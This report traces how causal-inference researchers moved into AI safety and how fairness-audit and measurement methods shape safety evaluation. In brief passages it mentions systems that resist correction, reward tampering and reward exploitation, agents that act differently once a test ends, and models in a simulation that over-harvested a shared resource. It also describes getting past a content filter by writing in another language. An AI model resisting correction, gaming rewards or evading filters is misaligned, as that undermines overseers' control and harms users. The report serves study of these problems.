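Carey took up causal models to work on safety problems, and the 2024 thesis criticizes the models for the problems they left unsolved. Tom Everitt, who co-authored much of that work, also started in safety. The best-documented movement between the two fields therefore begins with safety researchers who learned causal inference. People who already had causal training joined them from about 2022.

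### Two safety researchers who took up causal models

Everitt was studying the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at a wide range of mental tasks, before he published on causal diagrams. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the safety problems researchers had identified and the solutions they had proposed. Everitt was then at the Australian National University, where he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). His first papers on causal influence diagrams appeared in 2019, when he was at DeepMind.

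Carey came to safety from medicine. According to Carey's CV, Carey first earned a medical degree at Monash University and a master's in bioinformatics at Imperial College London. In 2016 and 2017 Carey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control advanced AI, and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre, before an engineering internship at OpenAI in 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ryan Carey*, Carey explains the interest in safety by saying that the chances of human-level AI within a few decades are "high enough to be concerning".

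Carey's early papers were about safety problems. A 2018 paper showed that a system built to learn a person's goals may still resist correction. A 2019 paper examined *quantilisation*, a proposed remedy for systems that fulfil an extreme version of their goal. Instead of taking the best action, the system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that a human demonstrator took. Carey concluded that the method has some good properties, but not for every kind of badly specified goal.

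Pearl's causal models came into this work through the 2019 conversations with Everitt at FHI. Carey writes in the thesis that they seemed to fit because an overseer's control of a system presumably means that the overseer's instructions have a causal effect on what the system does. Fairness had already been defined causally, which offered a precedent. Carey presented the first results in 2019 at a DeepMind safety seminar and at an AGI safety workshop in Iceland.

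Carey began formal training afterwards, starting a doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020 under Robin Evans, who works on causal inference. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded the doctorate. In *Ryan Carey*, a profile for the statistics department, Carey describes a long-standing interest in safety problems and a growing sense that causal models help with them and "are interesting in their own right".

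The Causal Incentives Working Group grew out of this collaboration. Carey and Everitt founded it to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. The founding date is late 2020 according to FHI, but 2021 according to Carey's CV. The other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. By the time of FHI's announcement, the group had four papers in conferences or journals. They covered the incentive criteria, reward tampering, games between several agents, and how agents learn when people override their actions.

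By July 2023 the group had 13 members, according to the tutorial slides by Carey and colleagues. Five were at Oxford, two at Google DeepMind, two at Imperial College London, and one each at King's College, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona. Some also came from the safety side. Matt MacDermott, who led the work on measuring goal-directedness, was a doctoral student at Imperial in a training centre for "Safe and Trusted AI". Sebastian Benthall of New York University had a link to fairness research, having written about the first fairness conference in 2018.

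Carey has since left full-time research on causal models. According to MATS's *Ryan Carey*, Carey did quantitative research at the trading firm Optiver, then became a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

### Four researchers who came from causal inference or picked it up on the way

Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens, Victor Veitch and Zhijing Jin all worked on causal inference before safety became a main part of their published work. Jin has described how she first heard about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The public biographies of the other three list their positions but don't give a reason for the change. These four documented cases can't show how common the move is without a count of everyone who made it.

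Bellot has the most conventional causal background of the four. His CV lists a doctorate in applied mathematics at Cambridge on machine learning for healthcare, with papers on subjects such as predicting which hospital patients will develop dangerously low blood sugar. He then spent a year at Columbia University, from June 2021, working on the foundations of causal inference with Elias Bareinboim, a former doctoral student of Pearl's. In May 2022 he joined DeepMind, where he describes his research as "Causality, Safety, and Alignment of AI systems".

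He changed jobs before his publications turned to safety. His CV has 31 papers up to 2024, and none of the titles mentions safety or alignment. Those from his time at DeepMind are mostly about estimating the effects of policies and combining data from several environments. His safety work became visible in 2025, with an essay in April on why causality matters for safety, the paper with Richens and Everitt on predicting agents from their behaviour, and an invited talk in July, *From Causal Models to AI Safety Guarantees*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. He may have taken up safety gradually after he was hired, or he may have been interested all along and the papers took time.

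Richens took a doctorate in quantum information theory and then moved into machine learning, according to Imperial College London's speaker biography *Dr Jonathan Richens*. At Babylon Health, a digital healthcare company, he applied causal inference to medicine and algorithmic fairness. He argued there that doctors diagnose by looking for the diseases that cause a patient's symptoms, while a system that only learns correlations can give dangerous diagnoses. In 2022 he and two co-authors published a causal definition of harm, in a paper that the Causal Incentives Working Group lists among its own. That paper may have connected his medical work to safety, since a definition of harm is useful for any AI system, medical or not. By July 2023 he was at Google DeepMind and in the working group, and he now gives his job as research scientist on the alignment team.

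Veitch also started in quantum physics, working on quantum computing at the University of Waterloo. According to his University of Chicago profile, he then earned a doctorate in statistics at Toronto and held a research post at Columbia with David Blei and Peter Orbanz. He is now an assistant professor at Chicago and a research scientist at Google, working on causal inference in machine learning and on "safe and credible AI systems".

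*Causality for Credible AI*, a student project Veitch offered at the University of Chicago, makes clearer what he means by "credible." Models that do well on held-out data often fail when the setting changes, or come to depend on irrelevant details. For example, a medical diagnosis shouldn't change when someone edits the patient's zip code, and a designer who knows that can build that requirement into the model and its tests. Causal researchers already had this question, and the project applies it to newer systems. Safety researchers care about the answer, but someone can work on the question without the concern about losing control of advanced AI that motivated Carey and Everitt.

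### Jin's route through language research

Jin's story is better documented, and she may have known about alignment before she trained in causal inference. In the podcast interview *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*, Filan asked her how she came to combine causality with language. She said she became interested in language processing as an undergraduate, and she thanked a friend from that time, Cynthia Chen, for introducing her to the goals of alignment and to a Berkeley laboratory that works on it. She didn't say when this happened, but her causal training came with her doctorate.

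She did that doctorate at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zürich, with Bernhard Schölkopf supervising the causal side and Mrinmaya Sachan the language side. In *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview for ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, she says this arrangement made it possible to combine the two. She also says her institute trusted her to develop her own direction even when it "wasn't widely recognized".

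The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, made Zhijing Jin a technical PhD fellow in 2022. According to the institute's biography, *Zhijing Jin*, her project was to use causal inference to make language models more robust and easier to explain, and to align them with human values. The biography lists robustness and explanation under *inner alignment*, which is about whether a system has learned the goal it was trained on, and human values under *outer alignment*, which is about whether that goal was the right one. Language researchers worked on robustness and explanation without these labels, so the fellowship partly gave existing work a new name.

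She now cites "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment" as a reason for her commitment, and studies how fine-tuning or tampering can weaken a model's safeguards. In the interview with Filan she described a simulation in which language models share a limited resource for a year. In each round, every model decides how much to harvest, the models hold a meeting where they can blame the greedy or set rules, and each then reflects and plans. Many of the models she tested, all from 2024 or before, used up the resource early on, including some that had been trained for safety. She is now an assistant professor at Toronto, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences (*Zhijing Jin* programme entry) supports her project with Sachan on distinguishing genuine reasoning in language models from memorised answers.

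Jin also argues that alignment needs causality. She told Filan that a safe agent must first know what each available action would lead to, which is a causal question, and then judge which of those consequences is better for other people. An agent learns mostly from observational data, but its choices are interventions. She had tested the first step by telling language models which variables correlate and asking which relationships must be causal. Off-the-shelf models of the time did barely better than guessing.

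### People who supplied tools and kept their own agenda

Some of the most useful contributors never changed fields. Bareinboim supervised Bellot's year at Columbia and developed methods that Bellot now applies to AI systems. He has also written with Sanghack Lee, one of the collaborators Carey thanks in the thesis. On a web page dated May 2026, Bareinboim summarises his programme as causal methods for AI, including fairness and explanation, and causal foundations for data science. He doesn't list safety as a separate programme there, though one of his laboratory's 2024 papers is about learning policies safely from incomplete information.

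Silvia Chiappa contributed in a similar way. She worked on path-specific fairness before she joined Ashurst, Carey and Everitt on the 2022 paper about fair labels. Bellot's CV lists several later papers with her, on bounding the effects of policies and on balancing data for fairness, but she isn't among the working group's 13 members in 2023. She and Bareinboim published methods that safety researchers and colleagues found uses for. There is no statement from either of them turning down safety work, so neither counts as having declined it.

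Evans, Carey's supervisor, also stayed in causal inference but let a student apply its methods to a different subject. Evans's *Our Group* now lists another doctoral student, Ayub Kharel, who works on generative models and AI safety.

### What carries over

Bellot's April 2025 essay, *Theories of impact for causality in AI safety*, is the fullest list of what causal researchers can contribute to AI safety. Its twelve arguments come from other people in the area and from his own research. He thinks the safety community has understated the case for causality. Most of the arguments are proposals for using causal methods, and only a few rest on finished results.

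The most developed proposal uses *transportability*, the study of when a finding from one setting holds in another. Bareinboim's group has worked on this for years, in areas such as health research. A made-up example shows how it could apply to an AI agent. Suppose that in testing, 90 per cent of the agent's tasks are routine and 10 per cent involve private data. It breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the routine tasks and 11 per cent of the private-data tasks, or 2 per cent overall. A customer then uses it for equal numbers of each. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the expected rate is

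$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 11\% = 6\%.$$

The 2 per cent rate from testing would have been badly misleading. The calculation fails if the agent also behaves differently within each kind of task, for instance because it has realised that the test is over. If the private-data tasks are of a kind that nobody tested, the rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50.5 per cent. Causal researchers are used to working out such ranges and finding which extra assumptions would narrow them. Bellot suggested doing this for an agent's choices in new environments, and his paper with Richens and Everitt did so later that year.

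Other methods carry over more directly:

- *Experimental design.* Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model behaves better when it is told that someone is monitoring it. If the monitored tests also happen to be the easier ones, the comparison is worthless. Assigning the message at random fixes this.
- *Policy evaluation.* It is often hard to find the best plan, but much easier to estimate the effects of a given one. An overseer could use existing data to check a plan that an AI system proposes.
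- *Causal discovery.* Methods that infer causal diagrams from data could help to recover an AI system's own model of the world.

Bellot also proposed using causal methods to find out what a system believes, for example whether it thinks age matters for success in a job. He and his co-authors later proved that behaviour alone can't show that such beliefs are fair, so these methods would need other evidence as well. He concedes in the essay that it is unclear whether causal definitions will suit every property safety researchers care about.

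### What a causal researcher has to learn

The Causal Incentives Working Group's website has one reading list on causality and another on AI safety. The causality list runs from Pearl's popular *The Book of Why* to his technical *Causality*, of which the group recommends chapters 1, 3 and 7. The safety list begins with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the group calls the book that "initiated the field", and includes Everitt's 2018 review and two online courses. A statistician who already knows the causal material still has to learn what safety researchers worry about and why they think those worries are plausible.

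Some habits from causal inference also need to change. Filan pointed out to Jin that causal methods usually rely on chance variation to tell causes from correlations, while a neural network is deterministic, so the same input always has the same effect. Jin answered that researchers can intervene on a network directly, as in mediation analysis, whereas neuroscientists have had to rely on patients with brain damage. Much of a causal statistician's skill lies in finding causes without experiments, as with smoking and cancer, where nobody could force people to smoke. That skill matters less inside a network, where experiments are easy to run, than in studying how a system in use affects people.

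Agents also differ from patients and lawns because they can react to a change in the rules. In the 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues distinguished between interventions made before and after an agent settles on a policy. Suppose one AI system writes code and another reviews it. If someone secretly makes the reviewer approve everything after the writer has learned its policy, the writer stays as careful as before. If the writer learns its policy knowing that the reviewer will approve everything, it has no reason to be careful. The question "what if the reviewer always approved?" therefore has two answers, whereas it would have only one in an ordinary causal diagram.

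Researchers on safety forums often discuss whether an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for other systems that reason the same way, such as copies of itself. A reader of Bellot's essay commented that beliefs about such puzzles affect how the forum LessWrong talks about causality. Someone asked Richens about a similar case during a discussion of the principle that correlated things must share a cause, unless one causes the other. In this case, the same program runs at opposite ends of the universe and the outputs match. He replied that if the program is deterministic, each output has probability 1 and so does the pair, so there is no correlation to explain. If both programs read out the same list of random bits, their outputs do correlate, but somebody must have copied the list, and the original list is the common cause.

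### Openings in late 2026

The routes these researchers took suggest where a newcomer might start. The dated evidence for most programmes is at least a year old, so a newcomer would need to ask the organisers whether a particular programme has a call open in October 2026.

| Opening | What it offers | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Project list by Bellot | Technical open problems in safety and causality, with an invitation to collaborate | None |
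| Causal Incentives Working Group | Meetings for people working on related topics, by contacting Everitt | April 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Technical PhD fellowships, such as Jin's | Jin's fellowship, 2022 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Research grants under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme | Jin's grant, around 2025 |
| MATS | Training in safety research, with Carey on the staff | None |

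Workshops are another way into safety research. Jin gave her interview at an alignment workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area run by the research organisation FAR.AI, and Bellot's 2025 talk was at a workshop on models of interventions. People who want a project before they commit to a programme can find suggestions from across the field in *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*, though few are specific to causality. Bellot's list best suits someone already trained in causal inference.

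## What do fairness researchers' methods add to safety evaluation?

An average error rate can hide the cases that go wrong most often, as with the AI agent that broke more rules for a customer than in testing. Fairness researchers had already found this problem in face-analysis software, where averages hid higher error rates for some groups of people, so they began to report results for each group separately. They also asked whether a score measures what it is named for, and they tested systems together with the people who use them. These practices now shape part of *safety evaluation*, the testing of AI systems for risks of harm.

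### Results for each group

An *audit* is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria, by its maker or by outsiders. The best-known audit in fairness research is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which appeared at the first FAccT conference. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female.

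Buolamwini and Gebru first checked the photograph collections that researchers used for such tests. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one collection and 86.2 per cent of another, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of the first. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. The table gives each service's error rate for each group.

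| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

(*Gender Shades* defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of a service's labels that were wrong. The published figures fit together only if they are the share of each group that the service got wrong.)

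Darker women were 21 per cent of the faces but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. With fewer of them in the collection, the errors would have been much harder to see. On the mix of faces in the first of the older collections, Microsoft's four rates would average

$$0.044 \times 20.8 + 0.160 \times 6.0 + 0.202 \times 1.7 + 0.594 \times 0 \approx 2.2\%.$$

Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone wouldn't have shown the full problem either. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker people, but 20.8 per cent for darker women. MIT News reported that two of the services misclassified more than 46 per cent of the women with the darkest skin, which is close to guessing.

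Even if the African parliaments published poorer photographs, photo quality can't explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members' skin types varied. Microsoft's classifier made no errors there on men or lighter women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker women. The audit doesn't establish what else causes the gap, though Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shape or ways of presenting gender might matter as well as skin. An audit like this belongs to what Pearl calls the level of seeing. It can establish that a disparity exists without a causal model, but working out how to remove the disparity may require one.

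In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies from the first audit to find out whether public criticism had changed anything. By August 2018, about 15 months after the first tests, the companies had cut their error rates for darker women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that they misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 per cent of darker women, respectively.

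This fits the idea that naming companies works, but there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can say how much they had improved without being named. The named companies might also have improved mainly on faces like those in the test. A later study, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), gives some reassurance about this. It found that Amazon's and Microsoft's services were generally more accurate than the services in the first audit, though the pattern across groups was similar. Accuracy was still lowest for African-American women on a second collection of photographs. The researchers also trained their own classifier, and its disparity was about as large as those in the original audit, so the companies' progress had evidently not fixed the problem for everyone who builds such a system.

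Safety researchers have a further reason to break down their results by group, because an attacker can choose the group on which a system performs worst. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English and 60 per cent in other languages. If 95 per cent of the test requests are in English, the filter's average is 97 per cent. An attacker who notices the difference can write in another language, and the filter will then block only 60 per cent of their requests.

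Outside auditors can usually test only a finished product. In 2020, Deborah Raji and co-authors described an internal audit that a company could run before release. It has five stages:

1. *Scoping*: the auditors review the intended use and the harm it might do.
2. *Mapping*: they find out who is involved in building the system and whom it will affect.
3. *Collecting artifacts*: they gather the documents that show how the team built it, including descriptions of the data and the model.
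4. *Testing*: they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the company's stated principles, and agree on what to fix or whether to abandon the product.

The internal audit procedure borrows from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers must leave a record that others can check. Because the auditors work for the company they are auditing, the procedure complements outside audits but can't replace them.

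### Does the score measure what it claims to?

Error rates for gender labels are fairly easy to define, although *Gender Shades* still had to use the services' two categories. Safety evaluations often concern something vaguer, such as bias, harmlessness or manipulation. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly a *latent construct*. To measure one, they have to choose something observable to stand for it, which they call *operationalisation*.

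In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many disputes about fairness are about the choice of a measure to stand in for a concept. One of their examples is software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. It could predict costs perfectly and still be unfair, because cost was a poor measure of need.

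Jacobs and Wallach use two tests from the social sciences. *Reliability* is whether repeated measurements agree, and *validity* is whether the score captures the construct. Validity in turn covers several questions, which can be applied to a benchmark that scores a chatbot's harmlessness by how many dangerous requests it refuses:

- Does the benchmark cover every important part of harmlessness? It leaves out bad advice given in answer to innocent questions.
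- Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing, such as complaints from users?
- Does it avoid measuring something else? A chatbot that refuses every request would score 100 per cent and be useless.
- What happens once people start using the score? Developers may train the chatbot to refuse too much.

Benchmarks often don't measure what they are meant to. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) describes a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score for associations that weren't harmful stereotypes.

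A test can also lose its validity when it is used for a new purpose. The data sets Winogender and WinoBias began as tests of whether a language model could tell which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers now commonly use them to assess bias in general, and that the approach has spread to image generators. A narrow test of gender and occupation has thus become a standard measure of social bias, even though it leaves out age, disability, religion and much else.

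In 2025, Wallach and a larger group applied the same theory to generative AI. They separate a broad concept with all its competing meanings, the precise definition a researcher adopts, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. For example, one laboratory might measure medical misinformation by counting only false statements and report a rate of 2 per cent. Another might also count answers that leave out an urgent warning and report 10 per cent. Readers who see only these numbers will conclude that the second laboratory's model is worse. If the laboratories also publish their definitions, doctors and patients can argue about whether omissions should count without needing to know how the test works.

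Developers usually ask several people to rate a model's answers and then merge the ratings into a single label, so an answer that three out of five raters call safe gets the same label as one that all five call safe. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports an analysis of two data sets used to train language models on human preferences. Raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. The rest reflected ambiguity or differences in what people value.

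Xu and co-authors want developers to recruit more varied raters and publish each rater's answers. The developer would still make a single decision about whether to release the model. Xu and co-authors compare this arrangement to a court that issues one binding ruling but also records the dissenting opinions.

### Failures outside the model

A model's score can be valid without showing the cause of an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and co-authors, set out an influential list of technical problems, including unwanted side effects, agents that exploit flaws in their reward, and systems that meet conditions unlike those in training. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that the vase mattered.

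Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared this vocabulary with real incidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They found that it described a range of the problems in deployed AI systems, but argued that understanding how systems and their safety mechanisms fail in real life requires a *sociotechnical* view, one that includes the people and institutions around the machine as well as the machine itself.

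Human oversight is one example of what this view adds. The 2016 paper treats oversight as a problem of limited feedback, which an agent must learn from because people can't check everything it does. Suppose a hospital employs a nurse to check a system's warnings, and the system produces 400 a day, nearly all false. The nurse will start to dismiss them, and a correct warning will go unread. This can happen even if the model has none of the faults on the 2016 list, and retraining it to be slightly more accurate might not help. The hospital would do better to reduce the nurse's workload or the number of warnings. The original list is still valid, since an agent that exploits its reward is a problem even in a well-run hospital.

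### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, turned the sociotechnical view into a plan for testing generative AI. They took one of its main ideas from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety in complex systems depends on how the parts interact and that checking each part separately isn't enough. Their framework has three layers:

- *Capability*: what the system and its components do in isolation. Evaluators use benchmarks, human ratings of answers, and *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
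- *Human interaction*: what happens to the people who use it. Evaluators run experiments, study users, or monitor how people use a released product.
- *Systemic impact*: what happens to institutions, the economy or the environment. Evaluators use pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

The layers don't have to be evaluated in order. A company can study the economic effects of an older technology before it has trained a model, and it can keep testing the model's capabilities after release. Weidinger and colleagues expect the main responsibility for capability to fall to model developers, for human interaction to the companies that build products, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside groups.

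They also surveyed existing evaluations of generative AI. Rauh and colleagues later extended the survey to more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 to mid-December 2023 and found three gaps.

The first gap is in evaluations of audio and video. In the 2023 survey, 75 per cent of evaluations tested text. Both versions of the survey found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, although systems that produced convincing voices and music already existed.

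Rauh and colleagues found few evaluations of malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or social and environmental damage. Evaluations were narrow even for well-studied risks. Of the 95 evaluations of unfair representation and toxic content, 23 per cent measured bias through links between gender and occupation.

The third gap is that few evaluations consider context. According to CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, 85.6 per cent of evaluations tested capability, which leaves 14.4 per cent for the two outer layers together. Rauh and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, because AI developers know and like automated benchmarks. Limited access is another reason, since outsiders can query a company's model but can't see its training data or filters.

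These counts describe published work up to the end of 2023. The survey covered only English-language publications, and companies may test their products on users without publishing the results. The counts also don't measure how good the evaluations were, so a risk with many evaluations may still be poorly understood.

### How a safe model can fail in use

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, they would check whether the system's statements are true and whether people would find them credible, since some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, misleads nobody. At the human interaction layer, they would test whether people are deceived and whether their beliefs change. They would also need to test remedies, because labelling some content as false can make people more likely to believe unlabelled false content. At the systemic layer,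 they would track public trust in the media or the amount of synthetic content online.

A chatbot that advises people on their symptoms, with invented numbers, shows how results can differ between layers. The risk is that the chatbot tells people who need urgent care that they can stay at home. Its developer tests it on 1,000 written cases, and it wrongly reassures the patient in 2 per cent of them. This is below the developer's limit of 3 per cent, so the chatbot passes.

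The written cases include every key symptom, but real people leave some out. When a key symptom is missing, the chatbot gives false reassurance 20 per cent of the time. People who write fluently in the chatbot's main language leave out a key symptom in 20 per cent of conversations, and other people do so in 70 per cent.

| Users | Share of users | Leave out a key symptom | Falsely reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
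| Fluent | 80% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Not fluent | 20% | 70% | 14.6% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 7.4% |

The overall rate is now 7.4 per cent, well over the developer's limit, although the model hasn't changed. Breaking down the result by group, as in *Gender Shades*, shows that one group is at much higher risk. If four in five users follow the bad advice they get, 5.9 per cent of users who need urgent care will stay at home because of the chatbot.

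Whether this is harmful depends on what the same people would have done without the chatbot. If 5 per cent would have stayed at home anyway, the chatbot makes things slightly worse, but if 10 per cent would have, it makes things better with the same errors. A capability test can't settle this because it doesn't compare outcomes with and without the chatbot.

At the systemic layer, suppose that a million people a year need urgent care and that 400,000 of them consult the chatbot. Without the chatbot, 50,000 of the million would wrongly stay at home. With it, about 53,700 would. But the health service also runs a telephone line staffed by nurses, and so many callers switch to the chatbot that the service closes the line. Among the 600,000 people who don't use the chatbot, the share who wrongly stay at home then rises from 5 to 8 per cent, which brings the total to about 71,700. Most of the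 extra harm falls on people who never used the chatbot, so even a careful study of its users would have missed it.

### The outer layers in practice

A trial that Andrew Bean and co-authors first released in 2025 tested the second layer in almost this situation. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than the control group. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, and some didn't pick out the right suggestion from the reply.

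Bean and co-authors also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations didn't predict how real people would fail. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that such simulations were too immature to rely on. The models in the trial date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 per cent shows that a model's score for medical knowledge is a poor guide to how much it helps people.

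Some harm builds up over months. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the student gradually comes to depend on the companion and lets it influence decisions. According to the essay, most safety evaluations would miss this because they test single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Evaluations that do involve people over several turns often assume the user has bad intentions.

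In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different types of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely.

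Another 2025 study followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI took part in the study, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the study shows that testing a tool in use can reveal benefits as well as harm, and that fewer errors found in review don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

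### Cost, delay and dangerous capabilities

Studies with people cost far more than benchmarks, which a developer can run every day during training. They can also be too small to detect harm. In the invented example, the chatbot raised the share of people who wrongly stayed at home from 5 to 5.9 per cent. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge the cost, and recommend combining cheap automated tests with occasional user studies. Companies' existing user-testing teams could also look for harm. Language models can replace some human raters, though a model may miss the same problems as the model it is judging.

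When developers run a cheap test often, its score can become a target that they work to improve, and it then stops being a good measure. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers. This is harder to do with an audit like *Gender Shades*, which gained its influence by publishing its method and naming the companies it audited.

Breaking down results by group can also harm the people in those groups. An evaluator who wants to compare error rates by ethnicity or sexual orientation needs to record those traits, which may expose people to surveillance or force them into categories they reject. Weidinger and colleagues accept that, for this reason, some evaluations shouldn't happen.

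Evidence from the outer layers can also come too late. Effects on employment or public trust may take years to appear, and by then a product may be hard to withdraw. Evaluating earlier leaves more room to change the design but gives less accurate results. Weidinger and colleagues suggest staged releases, forecasts, and studies of similar technologies to get some evidence early. They add that late evidence can still be useful because developers can update software after release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), by Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and others, draws a related lesson from transport, aerospace and medicine. Those fields refined their measures repeatedly and built institutions to apply them, so their first tests didn't have to be right.

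The hardest objection is that some capabilities are too dangerous to try out in the real world. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it to see whether anyone does would be reckless, so a capability test is the obvious first step. Weidinger and colleagues reply that the outer layers still apply in modified form. At the human interaction layer, evaluators can measure how hard it is for people to misuse the model, or how likely a user in a laboratory is to follow dangerous instructions by accident. At the systemic layer, they can model how a new pathogen might spread. A capability score alone could overstate or understate the risk, because a novice may be unable to carry out a correct procedure, while an expert may be able to fill the gaps in an incomplete one.

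The reply is weaker for an agent that does damage by itself, for example by breaking into a computer network. No user has to misunderstand or misuse it, so studying users reveals little about the danger. But people still grant the agent its permissions, read its logs and decide when to stop it, and Raji and Dobbe wanted evaluators to examine these safety mechanisms. A worrying capability test may be reason enough to hold back the release of such an agent, even if nobody has studied the outer layers, but a reassuring test can't show that the staff in charge would notice a problem in time.

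## Where did fairness and accountability researchers who took up safety go?

Thirteen people, all at Google DeepMind, published the three-layer evaluation framework in 2023. By then, methods from research on discrimination had reached a company that builds AI systems. Other fairness and accountability researchers took up safety questions at universities, non-profits and smaller companies. Most of those with a public record kept their old research question and applied it to generative AI under the name of safety. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is the clearest example of someone who changed research agendas.

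### Inside the companies

The DeepMind authors came from several fields. Laura Weidinger, the lead author, worked in technology policy and then studied human learning at a Max Planck institute in Berlin, according to The Gradient Podcast. While at DeepMind she was also writing a Cambridge doctorate on measuring the ethics of AI systems. Verena Rieser had long worked on conversational systems. Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, credits her with founding a DeepMind team called VOICES, which tries to make advanced models safer and more usable for diverse communities. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined in 2017 to anticipate the ethical consequences of the company's technology, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

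Of these co-authors, Stevie Bergman has the clearest background in fairness. She worked on Meta's Responsible AI Fairness team before joining DeepMind's ethics researchers, according to her Underline conference profile. In 2024 Bergman, Weidinger, Rieser and William Isaac, who also co-wrote the framework, published a sociotechnical approach to red teaming (listed in dblp). Red teaming is a standard safety method, but Bergman is still working on the same question, how AI affects people in different parts of the world.

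The titles of Weidinger's papers show when the name for her work changed from ethics to safety. Under *Selected Research*, she lists a 2021 paper called *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. A shorter version, whose co-authors included Kasirzadeh and the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, appeared at FAccT in 2022. Her next large paper, in 2023, had "safety" in its title. The podcast described her focus as AI ethics, and she now claims expertise in "AI safety evaluation". Throughout, she has studied what harm AI systems do to people and how to measure it. Her website used to give a DeepMind address and now names no employer, so it is unclear whether she still works there.

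Gabriel and Rieser don't fit this pattern, because neither started in fairness research. Other Google researchers have stayed close to fairness research without using the word "safety" as prominently. Jessica Schrouff studied responsible machine learning for health care before moving to DeepMind. Google Research's *Jessica Schrouff* describes her subject there as responsible AI and mentions a long-standing interest in fairness. Lora Aroyo came to safety from the study of data quality, a neighbouring field. She has led safety evaluations of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Google Research's *Lora Aroyo*.

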